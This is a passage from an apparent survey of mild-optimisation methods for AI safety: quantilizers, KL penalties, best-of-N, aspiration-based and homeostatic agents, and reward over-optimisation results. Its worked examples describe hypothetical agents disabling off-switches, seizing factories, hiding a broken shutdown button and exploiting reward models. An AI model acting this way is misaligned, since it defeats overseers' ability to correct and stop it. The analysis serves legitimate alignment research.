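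Cohen and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained a language model. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the fixed penalty became too small to matter. When they raised the penalty enough to stop this, the model never began to learn, so they switched to a fixed budget of KL divergence for each conversation.

In the factory, changing the score works better than changing the weight. If the designers score plans by the chance of making at least 100 clips, E scores only 0.0199 higher than D. With *β* = 0.1, the agent picks the better schedule 71% of the time and E 0.04% of the time, and it succeeds 95.6% of the time. These results are close to those of the quantilizer with *q* = 0.4. So a KL penalty can produce mild behaviour, but only if no plan scores far above the rest in units of *β*.

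### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-*N* sampling leaves the base model unchanged. The system draws *N* outputs from it, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. It can return an output *a* only if *a* is among the *N* draws, and the chance of that is at most *N* × *B(a)*, where *B(a)* is the base model's probability of producing *a*. No output becomes more than *N* times as likely as before, which is the quantilizer's cap with *q* = 1/*N*. Expected harm is therefore at most *N* times the base model's.

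For the factory, best-of-10 chooses E with probability 1 − 0.9999<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.001. The table compares it with a quantilizer, and with an agent that maximises expected clips while keeping its KL divergence within the amount the quantilizer uses:

| Method | KL divergence, in nats | Probability of E | Chance of at least 100 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.25 | 0.001 | 0.959 |
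| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.001 | 0.971 |
| Maximiser with a KL budget | 2.30 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The quantilizer does slightly better than best-of-10 because it gives the top plans all the probability that the cap allows. With the same KL divergence as the quantilizer, the maximiser makes E about 3,200 times as likely as before. KL divergence is an average over what the agent does, so an agent can make a rare action far more likely while adding little to the divergence, as long as it takes that action only some of the time. Raising the probability of E from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds less than 0.04 nats and multiplies the expected harm by 100.

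A tight cap on harm implies a small KL divergence, but the converse doesn't hold. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the divergence of best-of-N as log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* in an idealised case with continuous scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses the same expression as an upper bound. The expression equals 1.40 nats for 10 samples and 5.91 for 1,000, so it grows by only 4.5 nats while the cap on harm becomes a hundred times looser. With 10,000 samples, the factory system would choose E 63% of the time.

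### Measurements of over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how these methods affect the quality of a language model's answers. They needed far more judgements than people could supply, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

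For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form:

gold score = *d* × (*α* − *γ* log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and *α* and *γ* are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The score peaks when log *d* = *α*/*γ* − 1 and returns to its starting level when log *d* = *α*/*γ*. The KL divergence at that second point is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, whatever the constants.

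*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The same formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in *d* did about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for how it affects the curve.

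These measurements support limiting optimisation but also show why the limit is hard to set. The researchers could see where true quality peaked because they had the gold model. Developers have only the proxy, whose score is still rising when true quality starts to fall.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Plan E wins under a KL penalty because its score is thousands of times higher than the others. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study reward models whose errors can be this large. They treat the proxy as the true utility plus an error, and ask how quickly high values become rare. The chance of exceeding a value eventually shrinks at least as fast as some exponential in a light-tailed distribution, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

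Suppose the chance that a base-model output scores above *t* is 1/*t*³, which is a heavy tail. An agent could produce outputs that score above 10,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise behave like the base model. This adds at least 100 points to its average score, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.22 nats. If it instead produced outputs that score above a million one time in 10,000, it would also gain at least 100 points, but the divergence would be only 0.003 nats. By aiming for higher scores less often, the agent can make the divergence as small as it likes while still gaining at least 100 points. If the chance were *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, a light tail, both strategies would have a divergence of about 100 nats.

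Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the proxy is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to 0. If true utility is light-tailed, that policy's true utility is no higher than the base model's in the limit. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though they don't prove that true utility falls below the base model's.

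They also show that if the error and the true utility are light-tailed and independent, and true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough makes true utility as high as the designers like.

The same division applies to an agent that picks at random from the outputs scoring above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues suggest this agent as a model of a satisficer, but it is also a quantilizer, with *q* equal to the share of outputs that pass. If the errors are independent and their tails are sufficiently heavier than those of true utility, raising the threshold eventually returns average true utility to the base level, because nearly every output that passes does so because of a large error. The quantilizer's cap on harm still holds, but a very small *q* then brings no benefit.

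To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 random strings, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a version of Meta's language model Llama. The rewards looked light-tailed, except for an ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. If a policy produced the best string 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by about 13 nats and its average reward by less than 0.03.

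If reward errors are light-tailed, the fall in gold scores reported in 2022 needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, so the outputs a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad. In one of their examples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but occur only in outputs of middling quality. Almost all the highest scores then go to middling outputs that the model has overrated.

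A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, as the capped score did in the factory. But it isn't always the right choice, because an agent that trades shares on a clipped profit figure would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. The theorem shows that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty will more often increase both the reward and the divergence.

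### When the base model is only an imitation

A KL penalty keeps the agent close to an imitator, which is a model of human behaviour, rather than to the behaviour itself. Cohen and colleagues show that the imitator and the behaviour can be very different. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001 because it can't rule the action out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of 0 from the imitator but an infinite one from the person.

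Their main theorem is about an idealised imitator that considers every computer program as an explanation of what people have done so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts human behaviour, a slightly longer one predicts the same behaviour until some new event happens, and then maximises the agent's reward. If the extra instructions take 1,000 bits, the longer program has at least 2<sup>−1000</sup> times the weight of the shorter one. Past data can't distinguish the two programs because they have made identical predictions.

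An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to near-optimal reward-seeking. This adds at most 1,000 bits (about 693 nats) of KL divergence over its remaining lifetime, however long it runs. More training data helps only by including simple events that would otherwise have been new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

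A cap on the probability ratio gives better protection here. Suppose the imitator gives the switch a probability of 2<sup>−1000</sup>. A KL budget of 10 bits lets the agent switch about 1% of the time. A quantilizer that chooses whole-lifetime plans with *q* = 1/1,024 also stays within 10 bits, but it can make the switch at most 1,024 times as likely as the imitator does, so the switch effectively never happens. Like the earlier guarantees, this one fails if the agent quantilizes each step separately.

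Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and got more reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The base model wrote the student's replies and was also the reference for the KL limit. With a limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply scored 0.5 for neutral tone. Nearly all the KL divergence came at the start, because once the conversation had gone silent, the base model also gave silence a high probability.

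With a budget of 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same strategy with moderate success. That budget would let it regularly do something that happens once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data fall silent even that often. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversations above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons, and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per word.

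The experiment shows an agent exploiting a simple pattern that the imitator fails to rule out. It doesn't show the last step of the theory, that near-optimal behaviour is simple enough to incur only a small KL penalty. The idealised imitator also can't be run as a program.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three models put an action at 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the imitator puts it at 0, and no agent with a finite KL budget can take it. As long as the set contains the true model, which a suitable setting makes very likely, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody knows how to compute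 a good approximation of this imitator for a large model.

### Three theoretical papers from 2026

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers must tell an agent about their preferences before it can safely maximise. Their agent knows its environment, and its objective depends only on outcomes. They assume that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, and unrelated to which outcomes the agent can reach. They also have in mind a world where an agent without knowledge is harmless, like a robot with random controls that falls over, while a capable agent with an arbitrary goal does terrible damage. The number of bits the objective must contain is then at least:

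*D* / *p*

*p* is a capable agent's chance of bringing about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome with the highest average. *D* is a KL divergence that compares the safety threshold with the results of optimising an arbitrary goal. If the threshold is 0.5, the value for an arbitrary goal is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by assuming that specifying one safe outcome takes terabytes, and that the designers need to specify millions or billions of them because most will be out of reach. The case against maximising depends heavily on these guesses, and on how well an agent can generalise from one outcome to another.

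Their result on limited optimisation uses the KL penalty. The base distribution is uniform over the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designers' preferences. If some of these policies are better than others, then for any positive number of bits, however small, there is an objective containing at most that many bits, and a penalty weight, with which the agent outperforms the base distribution. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The result doesn't identify which objective or weight to use, and the improvement may be tiny.

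Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, assume that training guarantees some similarity between the agent's values and human ones, and ask whether a disastrous set of values can still pass. By disastrous they mean that human value falls to its minimum as the agent's optimising power grows without limit. They use three models:

- In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, disastrous values can pass if training allows the agent to be wrong about even one state.
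- In a continuous world, they can pass however strict the test, because the agent may overrate a tiny region around the worst state.
- If the agent cares about everything people care about but weighs it differently, the outcome can be as bad as the worst state in which nothing could improve without something else getting worse. A restaurant agent might give up customer satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

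One example from Cross and colleagues is a railway junction with four settings. People value the first three at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which crashes the trains, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. If a trusted operator chooses the settings with probabilities 0.9, 0.05, 0.049 and 0.001, the average human value is 0.86. An agent with a KL penalty of *β* = 0.1 raises the average to 0.90 and crashes the trains 0.3% of the time. At *β* = 0.01 it crashes them 96% of the time. The theorems cover only the limit as *β* goes to 0. They show that disastrous values exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers but prove nothing about them.

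Wahi works out a complete example with five possible outputs, in which two proxies make different mistakes:

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base model's average true reward is 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs. As the KL penalty gets weaker, true reward rises to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 at *β* = 0.05. Best-of-N reaches 0.68 with 8 samples and then falls towards 0.10 as *N* grows. Wahi doesn't include a quantilizer, but one with *q* = 0.2 would draw only from outputs c, d and e, for an average true reward of 0.79. With *q* = 0.005, it would always choose e, which has a true reward of 0.10.

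Proxy B overrates output a, the most common one, so both methods lower true reward as soon as they make it more likely. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 would always choose a and get no true reward. Staying close to the base model doesn't help much when the proxy's worst mistake is about an output the base model already produces half the time.

Wahi also states a general bound. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width *M*, a KL divergence of *K* can increase the average error by at most *M* × √(*K*/2). At 0.02 nats the limit is a tenth of *M*, which may be a useful guarantee for scores between 0 and 1. For a score that counts clips, *M* can be close to a million, so the limit can be nearly 100,000 clips, which is too loose to be useful.

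### What the base model does when asked to stop

These methods limit how far a model departs from its base model, but they do not by themselves make the model accept shutdown. Suppose a base model ignores 5% of shutdown requests, and the proxy always scores finishing the work above stopping. Best-of-10 would then ignore 40% of requests, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would ignore 50%. With a KL penalty, if the proxy scores finishing one point higher than stopping and *β* is 0.1, the model would ignore 99.9%. If the proxy always scored stopping higher, all three methods would make the model comply more often than the base model does.

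## Aspiration-based agents: planning for a target range

Quantilizers and KL penalties still rank plans by a score but limit how hard the agent pursues it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that has no such score. The agent tracks several measures, such as clips made and money spent, without combining them into one number. It aims to make their expected totals fall inside a region the designers consider acceptable, called the aspiration set. If the set has an upper limit on clips, making too many is as much a failure as making too few.

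For example, a shopper might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. Ten oranges for nine euros would be acceptable, and so would four oranges and six apples for ten euros. The designers settle the trade-offs when they define the set of acceptable outcomes, so the agent doesn't need an exchange rate between fruit and money.

The design is part of SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximising agents. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research supervised the paper. The project assumes that a highly capable AI must not maximise any function of the state of the world. It also assumes that programmers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world, so the whole agent cannot be one large neural network.

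### Hitting a target in two steps

With a single measure, the aspiration can be one number. In an example from SatisfIA, an agent wants apples from a market. It can stay at home, walk, or take public transport, which has a one-in-three chance of arriving too late. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

The agent first works backwards to find which expected totals are possible. At the market, it can randomise between buying one pack of apples and two to get any average from 3 to 6. Public transport gets it there two times in three, so that option averages 2 to 4 apples.

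| Place | Action | Possible expected apples |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Buy one or two packs | 3 to 6 |
| Home | Stay | 0 |
| Home | Take public transport | 2 to 4 |
| Home | Walk | 3 to 6 |

From home, any average between 0 and 6 is therefore possible. The crudest way to average 3.5 is to walk and buy six apples with probability 7/12, and to stay at home otherwise. SatisfIA rejects this method because it relies on extremes. An agent using it to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

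The actual algorithm uses intermediate actions:

1. For each action, find the value in its range that is closest to the target.
2. Pick one action whose value is at or below the target, and one whose value is at or above it.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
4. After seeing where the action led, set a new target at the same relative position in the new state's range.

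Suppose the target is 1 apple. Staying at home gives 0, and the closest public transport can get is an average of 2, so the agent chooses each with probability one half. If it takes public transport and reaches the market, its new target is the bottom of the range available there, so it buys one pack. It comes home with 3 apples one time in three, for an average of exactly 1.

If the target is 3.5, the agent can meet it by taking public transport, without mixing at the first step. The target is three quarters of the way from 2 to 4, so on reaching the market the agent aims for three quarters of the way from 3 to 6, which is 5.25. It buys two packs with probability 0.75 and one pack with probability 0.25. This makes up for the third of trips that fail, so its average is 2/3 × 5.25 + 1/3 × 0 = 3.5.

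The guarantee covers only the average, and no single trip produces 3.5 apples. SatisfIA proves that, with a world model that predicts correctly, some policy meets the target if and only if the target lies in the starting range, and that the algorithm meets every such target.

### Several measures at once

With two measures, the possible expected totals form a polygon instead of an interval. Dima and colleagues compute them with the same backward reasoning. Write *F(s)* for the set of totals that are possible from state *s*, and *F(s, a)* for those that are possible if the agent starts with action *a*. Then:

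*F(s, a)* = Σ *P(s′; s, a)* × (*gain* + *F(s′)*)

*F(s)* = all averages of the sets *F(s, a)*, with any probabilities for the actions

Here *P(s′; s, a)* is the probability that the action leads to state *s′*, and *gain* is the change in each measure during that transition. The exact sets can have many corners, so the agent replaces each set with a simpler shape inside it, such as a triangle for two measures or a tetrahedron for three. Each corner of the simpler shape is the expected result of following one fixed reference policy. With *d* measures, the agent needs *d* + 1 such policies, whose results must surround a point in the aspiration set.

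At each step, the agent freely picks one available action, plus one counterweight action for each corner. For each of these actions, it moves a copy of the aspiration set towards what the action can achieve, and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit. It then looks for action probabilities that bring the mixture back inside the original set, while giving the freely chosen action as much probability as possible. Dima and colleagues prove that such probabilities always exist. After acting and seeing the result, the agent fits the set for the action it took into the shape for the new state and repeats the procedure.

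This guarantees that the expected totals fall within the aspiration set, as long as some part of the set is achievable and the agent has suitable reference policies. The proof assumes a finite environment with known probabilities, in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. Including the time in each state is enough to meet the last condition.

The preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. After that, the time needed for each decision is proportional to the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of states. If the aspiration set is a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions, the time per decision grows with the fourth power of the number of measures. By contrast, a quantilizer that draws from complete policies would have to search a set of policies that grows exponentially with the number of states.

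Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find the reference policies. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of measures *d* from one to eight, in random environments lasting ten steps. The search needed fewer than 2*d* + 1 attempts on average, which supports their conjecture that the effort grows in proportion to *d*.

### The factory with an upper limit

An upper limit makes a large difference to plan E, seizing factories, which makes a million clips. Suppose the designers want an expected total of exactly 100. The agent could mix the usual routine, which makes 90, with any of the other plans:

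| Mixed with the usual routine | Probability of the other plan |
|---|---|
| B: better schedule | 0.67 |
| C: overtime | 0.40 |
| D: buying up all local wire | 0.25 |
| E: disabling the off-switch and seizing factories | 0.00001 |

The agent can choose E only once in 100,000 times, because choosing it more often would raise the average above the target. Trusted human managers choose it ten times as often. But an agent that mixes the usual routine with E makes at least 100 clips only 20% of the time, even though its average is on target.

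A second measure can deal with this. Dima and colleagues note that a measure can record whether an event happens, in which case the measure's expected total is the event's probability. The designers could ask for between 100 and 110 clips on average and at least a 0.9 chance of making 100. The better schedule meets both conditions on its own. No mixture that meets them can include E with a probability above about six in a million.

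The protection works only because E makes so many clips. In another possible plan, F, the agent disables the off-switch and then runs the better schedule. F makes 105 clips on average with at least a 0.95 chance of success, so it satisfies the same conditions as B, and the aspiration set gives the agent no reason to prefer one over the other.

An agent whose target range has no upper limit starts out as a single-threshold satisficer. As it shrinks its aspiration sets from step to step, later sets may have an upper limit below the maximum. The agent can then avoid maximising in some situations where an ordinary satisficer would have to.

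### Criteria for choosing among acceptable policies

Usually only one policy, or a few equivalent ones, maximises a given score, but many can produce a score within a target range. For instance, walking to the market and taking public transport can both yield an average of 3.5 apples. SatisfIA aims to use this freedom to favour policies that are safer by general standards, such as how much they change the world or how unusual they are. The hope is that such standards can work without detailed knowledge of human values.

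Dima and colleagues discuss four criteria in some detail. None of them is about shutdown directly, but three could affect whether the agent tampers with its off-switch:

| Criterion | What it favours | Likely effect on the off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Actions that improve an imperfect world model | No clear effect |
| Low variance | Results that stay close to the average | May favour disabling it |
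| Low disordering potential | States from which the agent could not make the future very unpredictable | Usually favours leaving it alone |
| Closeness to a default policy | Actions that people would take in a similar task | Favours leaving it alone if people do |

A preference for low variance can be unsafe because it can give an agent a reason to disable its off switch. In the apple example, the preference favours walking, which has a variance of 1.25, over public transport, which has a variance of 7.25. But a possible shutdown also makes results less predictable. If the factory agent would otherwise make 105 clips, a 10% chance that somebody switches it off first adds a standard deviation of 31.5 clips, which the agent can remove by disabling the switch.

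Disordering potential measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent malfunctioned or set out to cause disorder. It is the highest Shannon entropy that any policy could produce in the sequence of future states. If every action has only one possible result, it equals the logarithm of the number of futures the agent could bring about. An agent that has seized factories could bring about far more futures than one that runs a normal shift.

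The measure also includes unpredictability caused by people. Suppose an agent has ten two-way choices ahead of it, and there is a 0.5 probability that people will switch it off before the first. Its disordering potential is 4.2 nats with the switch working and 6.9 with the switch disabled, so the criterion favours leaving the switch alone. With only one choice left, the figures are 1.0 and 0.7, so the criterion favours disabling it. With two choices left, the figures are equal.

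The default policy gives the clearest protection. If human managers use the better schedule, B, 30% of the time and plan F once in 10,000, F departs from the default by 8 nats more than B does. Dima and colleagues suggest weighting each action by exp(−loss), where the loss combines all the criteria, because having the agent minimise any of them would bring back extreme choices. If the loss for a single choice is just the departure from the default in nats, the agent picks each candidate in proportion to its probability under the default policy, so it chooses F about once for every 3,000 times it chooses B. This is close to what a quantilizer does and relies on the same kind of trusted distribution.

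### When people may interfere

A critic of the project argued that conflicting goals cause the danger and that maximisation is a side issue. Even an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may be most likely to succeed if it removes people's ability to shut it down. Turner's theorems on power-seeking, which extend beyond maximisers, support this argument.

Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem and described his approach as an ingredient that safety may require, not a complete plan. He wants the agent to choose among adequate plans using explicit safety criteria, especially ones that measure the agent's power and resources at each step. He does not rely on a random choice because dangerous plans may be too common for that to avoid them. He also wants the system to refuse tasks that conflict with other people's foreseeable goals.

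The target conflicts with accepting shutdown only if the agent can't meet it without disabling the off-switch. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that people will switch off the factory agent before it makes any clips. The better schedule now averages 94.5 clips and overtime averages 103.5, so an agent with a target of 100 to 110 can switch to overtime and accept the risk of shutdown. It treats that risk as it treated the risk of missing the market. If the probability is 0.5, even buying up all the wire averages only 65 clips, and every policy that meets the target has to disable the off-switch some of the time.

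Requiring high reliability leaves the agent less room to meet its target without interfering with shutdown. With a 10% chance of shutdown, no ordinary plan makes 100 clips more than 88% of the time, so an agent asked for 90% reliability has to interfere. The designers would therefore need to know roughly how likely a shutdown is before they set the required reliability. Choosing a fixed reward for shutdown poses a similar problem, although a whole range of reliability figures may work.

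The designers could also limit interference directly. Dima and colleagues allow aspiration sets that require some events to have a high probability and others a low one, so the designers could require the chance of the agent disabling its off-switch to stay below 0.001. A maximiser with a penalty for tampering will still tamper if the extra clips outweigh the penalty, but an aspiration-based agent doesn't trade clips against tampering. If it can't make enough clips within that limit, the task is infeasible, and the designers have to decide in advance what the agent should do then.

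This would still cover only the kinds of interference the designers describe in the world model. Talking people out of a shutdown, or building software that ignores a shutdown, would need separate entries. Thornley's doubts about training an agent to dislike tampering also apply here.

### Homeostatic goals

Another approach is modelled on biology. The body keeps its temperature near a fixed value, and too much heat is as harmful as too little. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), Roland Pihlakas argues that AI systems should have several goals of this kind, each with a set point and a penalty for deviating in either direction.

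The form of the penalty affects how the agent balances its goals. Suppose an agent can be 10 units away from each of two set points, or 20 units away from one and exactly at the other. If the penalty equals the deviation, the total is 20 either way. If the penalty is the square of the deviation, the totals are 200 and 400, so the agent prefers to spread the deviation across both goals. For goals without a natural upper limit, such as profit, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, which also make balanced outcomes preferable.

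Unlike the aspiration-based design, this approach can leave maximisation in place. An agent that minimises its total penalty is an expected utility maximiser whose utility peaks at the set points. It has no use for a million clips, but it may go to great lengths to keep exactly 100. The discussion under Pihlakas's post covers whether it would build walls around them. The reply was that walls do protect against theft and decay, but that nobody really needs the number to stay at 100 at all times, since some deeper need lies behind the request. That is a reason for designers to specify the deeper need, but it doesn't stop an agent given only the number from building the walls.

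Pihlakas also claims a benefit for corrigibility. People can change the set points, and the agent then works towards the new ones. He expects the goals "be agreeable" and "avoid harming the human operators", if the agent has them, to act as a persistent partial off-switch, or at least to curb manipulation. The agent could still offer a few honest counterarguments.

The qualification "partial" matters because, until a set point is changed, the agent judges the future by its existing ones. If people want to lower the target from 100 clips to 50, the agent counts the result as a shortfall of 50, with a squared penalty of 2,500. It accepts the change only if resisting would incur a larger penalty under its other goals. Bounded goals limit how much the agent can gain by resisting, but the designers still have to weight the goals correctly.

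### Tests of homeostasis in language models

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can pursue such goals when a prompt describes them. They used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four text-based simulations. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps. At every step, the model saw its full history and a separate reward for each objective, and answered with one or two whole numbers.

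In the simplest homeostatic task, the model had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. Both models largely succeeded. A harder version had two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. The model could add to either but could not subtract, so it sometimes had to wait. It earned one point for each unit it added. When a quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost ten points per step for every unit of deviation, including the first 10, so it lost 110 points for being 11 units over.

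Both models sometimes pushed one quantity far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps and then began adding to the second quantity at nearly every step, so that quantity ended 227 units too high. In another, it added 15 units at step 31, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325. The quantity was then 10,984 units above the target, so the model earned 325 points for its addition and lost 109,840 for the excess.

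Another task had two goals with diminishing returns. The model could harvest up to 10 units per step and divide them between the goals, and it lost points for imbalance between their totals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its harvest at first but gave everything to the first goal from step 11 onwards, ending with totals of 1,076 and 154. Under the paper's formulas, this harvest earned about 254 points over the whole run, while an even split would have earned about 337. The imbalance penalty in the last step alone was 460 points.

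The fourth simulation involved a renewable stock of potatoes. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too many and slowed their regrowth. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 but, in one run, repeatedly harvested 2, 3 and 4, although it could have taken 5 at every step without reducing the stock.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, 2025) reports that a model which fell into one of these patterns usually did not recover. A sentence in the prompt advising the model to balance its goals helped considerably in the task with diminishing returns, but it did not always work. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini ended with totals of 125 and 1,105.

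The models lost enormous amounts of reward in the logged runs, so it is hard to describe them as maximising it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models tend to copy their recent answers. Harvests that rise by five at a time, or cycle through the same three numbers, fit that explanation well. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suspect that training on a simple sum of different rewards teaches models to neglect some goals in favour of others, but they did not test this.

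The study doesn't report how often each failure occurred. Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked through the logs by hand and published selected examples, along with the raw data. Both models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them. The tests also don't show whether a model trained on homeostatic rewards would do better, since these models only received the goals in a prompt.

*Research agenda for training aligned AIs using concave utility functions* (2025) proposes to find out by using set points and diminishing returns as reward functions in reinforcement learning and in fine-tuning language models. As of July 2026, the posts listed by Three Laws, the research collective behind this work, include an obedience experiment on language models but no results from that training. For the aspiration-based design, Dima and colleagues mention preliminary experiments suggesting that an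 agent can learn the ranges it needs for a single measure. Their published simulations measure how much computation the algorithm needs and don't include an off-switch.

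## Whether satisficers and quantilizers accept shutdown

Mild optimisation doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown, and it isn't required either. A maximiser that scores points only for being off, for example, never resists shutdown, although it will try to make its operators press the button.

The factory agent shows how the two properties come apart when a press is likely. Suppose the operators press the button before work starts with probability 0.5, unless the agent has disabled it, and a press means no clips. Plans A to D then make half as many clips on average, while E, which disables the switch, still makes a million:

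| Plan | Expected clips | Chance of at least 100 | Passes a threshold of 100 expected clips? | Choice of a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: usual routine | 45 | 0.10 | no | 0 |
| B: better schedule | 52.5 | 0.475 | no | 0 |
| C: overtime | 57.5 | 0.485 | no | 0.9 |
| D: buying up all local wire | 65 | 0.49 | no | 0.099 |
| E: disabling the off-switch and seizing factories | 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | yes | 0.001 |

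A satisficer with a threshold of 100 has to choose E, as it did when the machine broke. The better schedule meets the threshold only if the chance of a press is below about 5%. The limit is 13% for overtime and 23% for buying the wire. The satisficer therefore leaves the switch alone when people are unlikely to use it, but has to disable it when they probably will.

Lowering the threshold to 50 would make B, C and D acceptable again, but the designers would have to know the chance of a press in advance. They could instead score each plan only on the runs in which nobody presses the button. The better schedule would then score 105 again, so the satisficer would no longer need E, though it could still choose E. But like utility indifference, this score rewards managing the news. A satisficer that fell short of its threshold could raise its score by arranging for a press whenever production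 went badly.

### The quantilizer's chance of resisting

Halving the output of the four ordinary plans doesn't change their order, so the quantilizer chooses as it did before. It usually picks overtime, and the operators switch it off about half the time, so its chance of making 100 clips falls to 0.49.

Designers can apply the quantilizer's limit on harm directly to shutdown. If they count every plan that interferes with the switch as one unit of harm and every other plan as zero, the agent's chance of interfering is at most 1/*q* times the chance under the trusted distribution. The limit covers kinds of interference nobody thought to list, which partly answers Thornley's worry about training an agent to dislike tampering.

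Quantilizers accept shutdown reliably only if people in the trusted distribution very rarely interfere with it. Suppose 2% of managers tape over the emergency stop to keep the line moving. Even the usual routine then makes 90 clips, more than any plan that leaves the stop working, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 tapes over the stop about 20% of the time. If 10% of managers did it, the quantilizer would always do it. It is also unclear whose behaviour to copy. Managers' records show how people treat a machine's stop button, but managers have no off-switch themselves, and people facing a threat to their lives would be a poor model for an agent that should accept shutdown.

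A corrigible agent should also report a broken shutdown button, but a quantilizer can fail to do so even when the trusted people usually would. Suppose the button breaks and managers report it nine times out of ten. Ordinary plans average 45 to 65 clips if the fault is reported and someone fixes the button, and 90 to 130 if the agent keeps quiet. The plans that keep quiet therefore fill the top tenth, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 practically never reports the fault.

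The quantilizer also keeps its incentive to resist shutdown, which Soares and colleagues wanted removed. It still ranks E first, and the one time in a thousand that it draws E, it carries out the plan as competently as a maximiser would.

### Turner's counting argument

The factory's numbers are invented, so we can't use them to estimate how often an agent would benefit from staying on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) addressed this question more generally in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments in which people can shut the agent down have these symmetries. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the argument to agents that don't maximise, including satisficers and some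 quantilizers.

Their main example is the video game Pac-Man. The agent can go left, where a ghost kills it, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, each a permutation of the others. A maximiser chooses death in the two orders where death has the highest utility, and stays alive in the other four.

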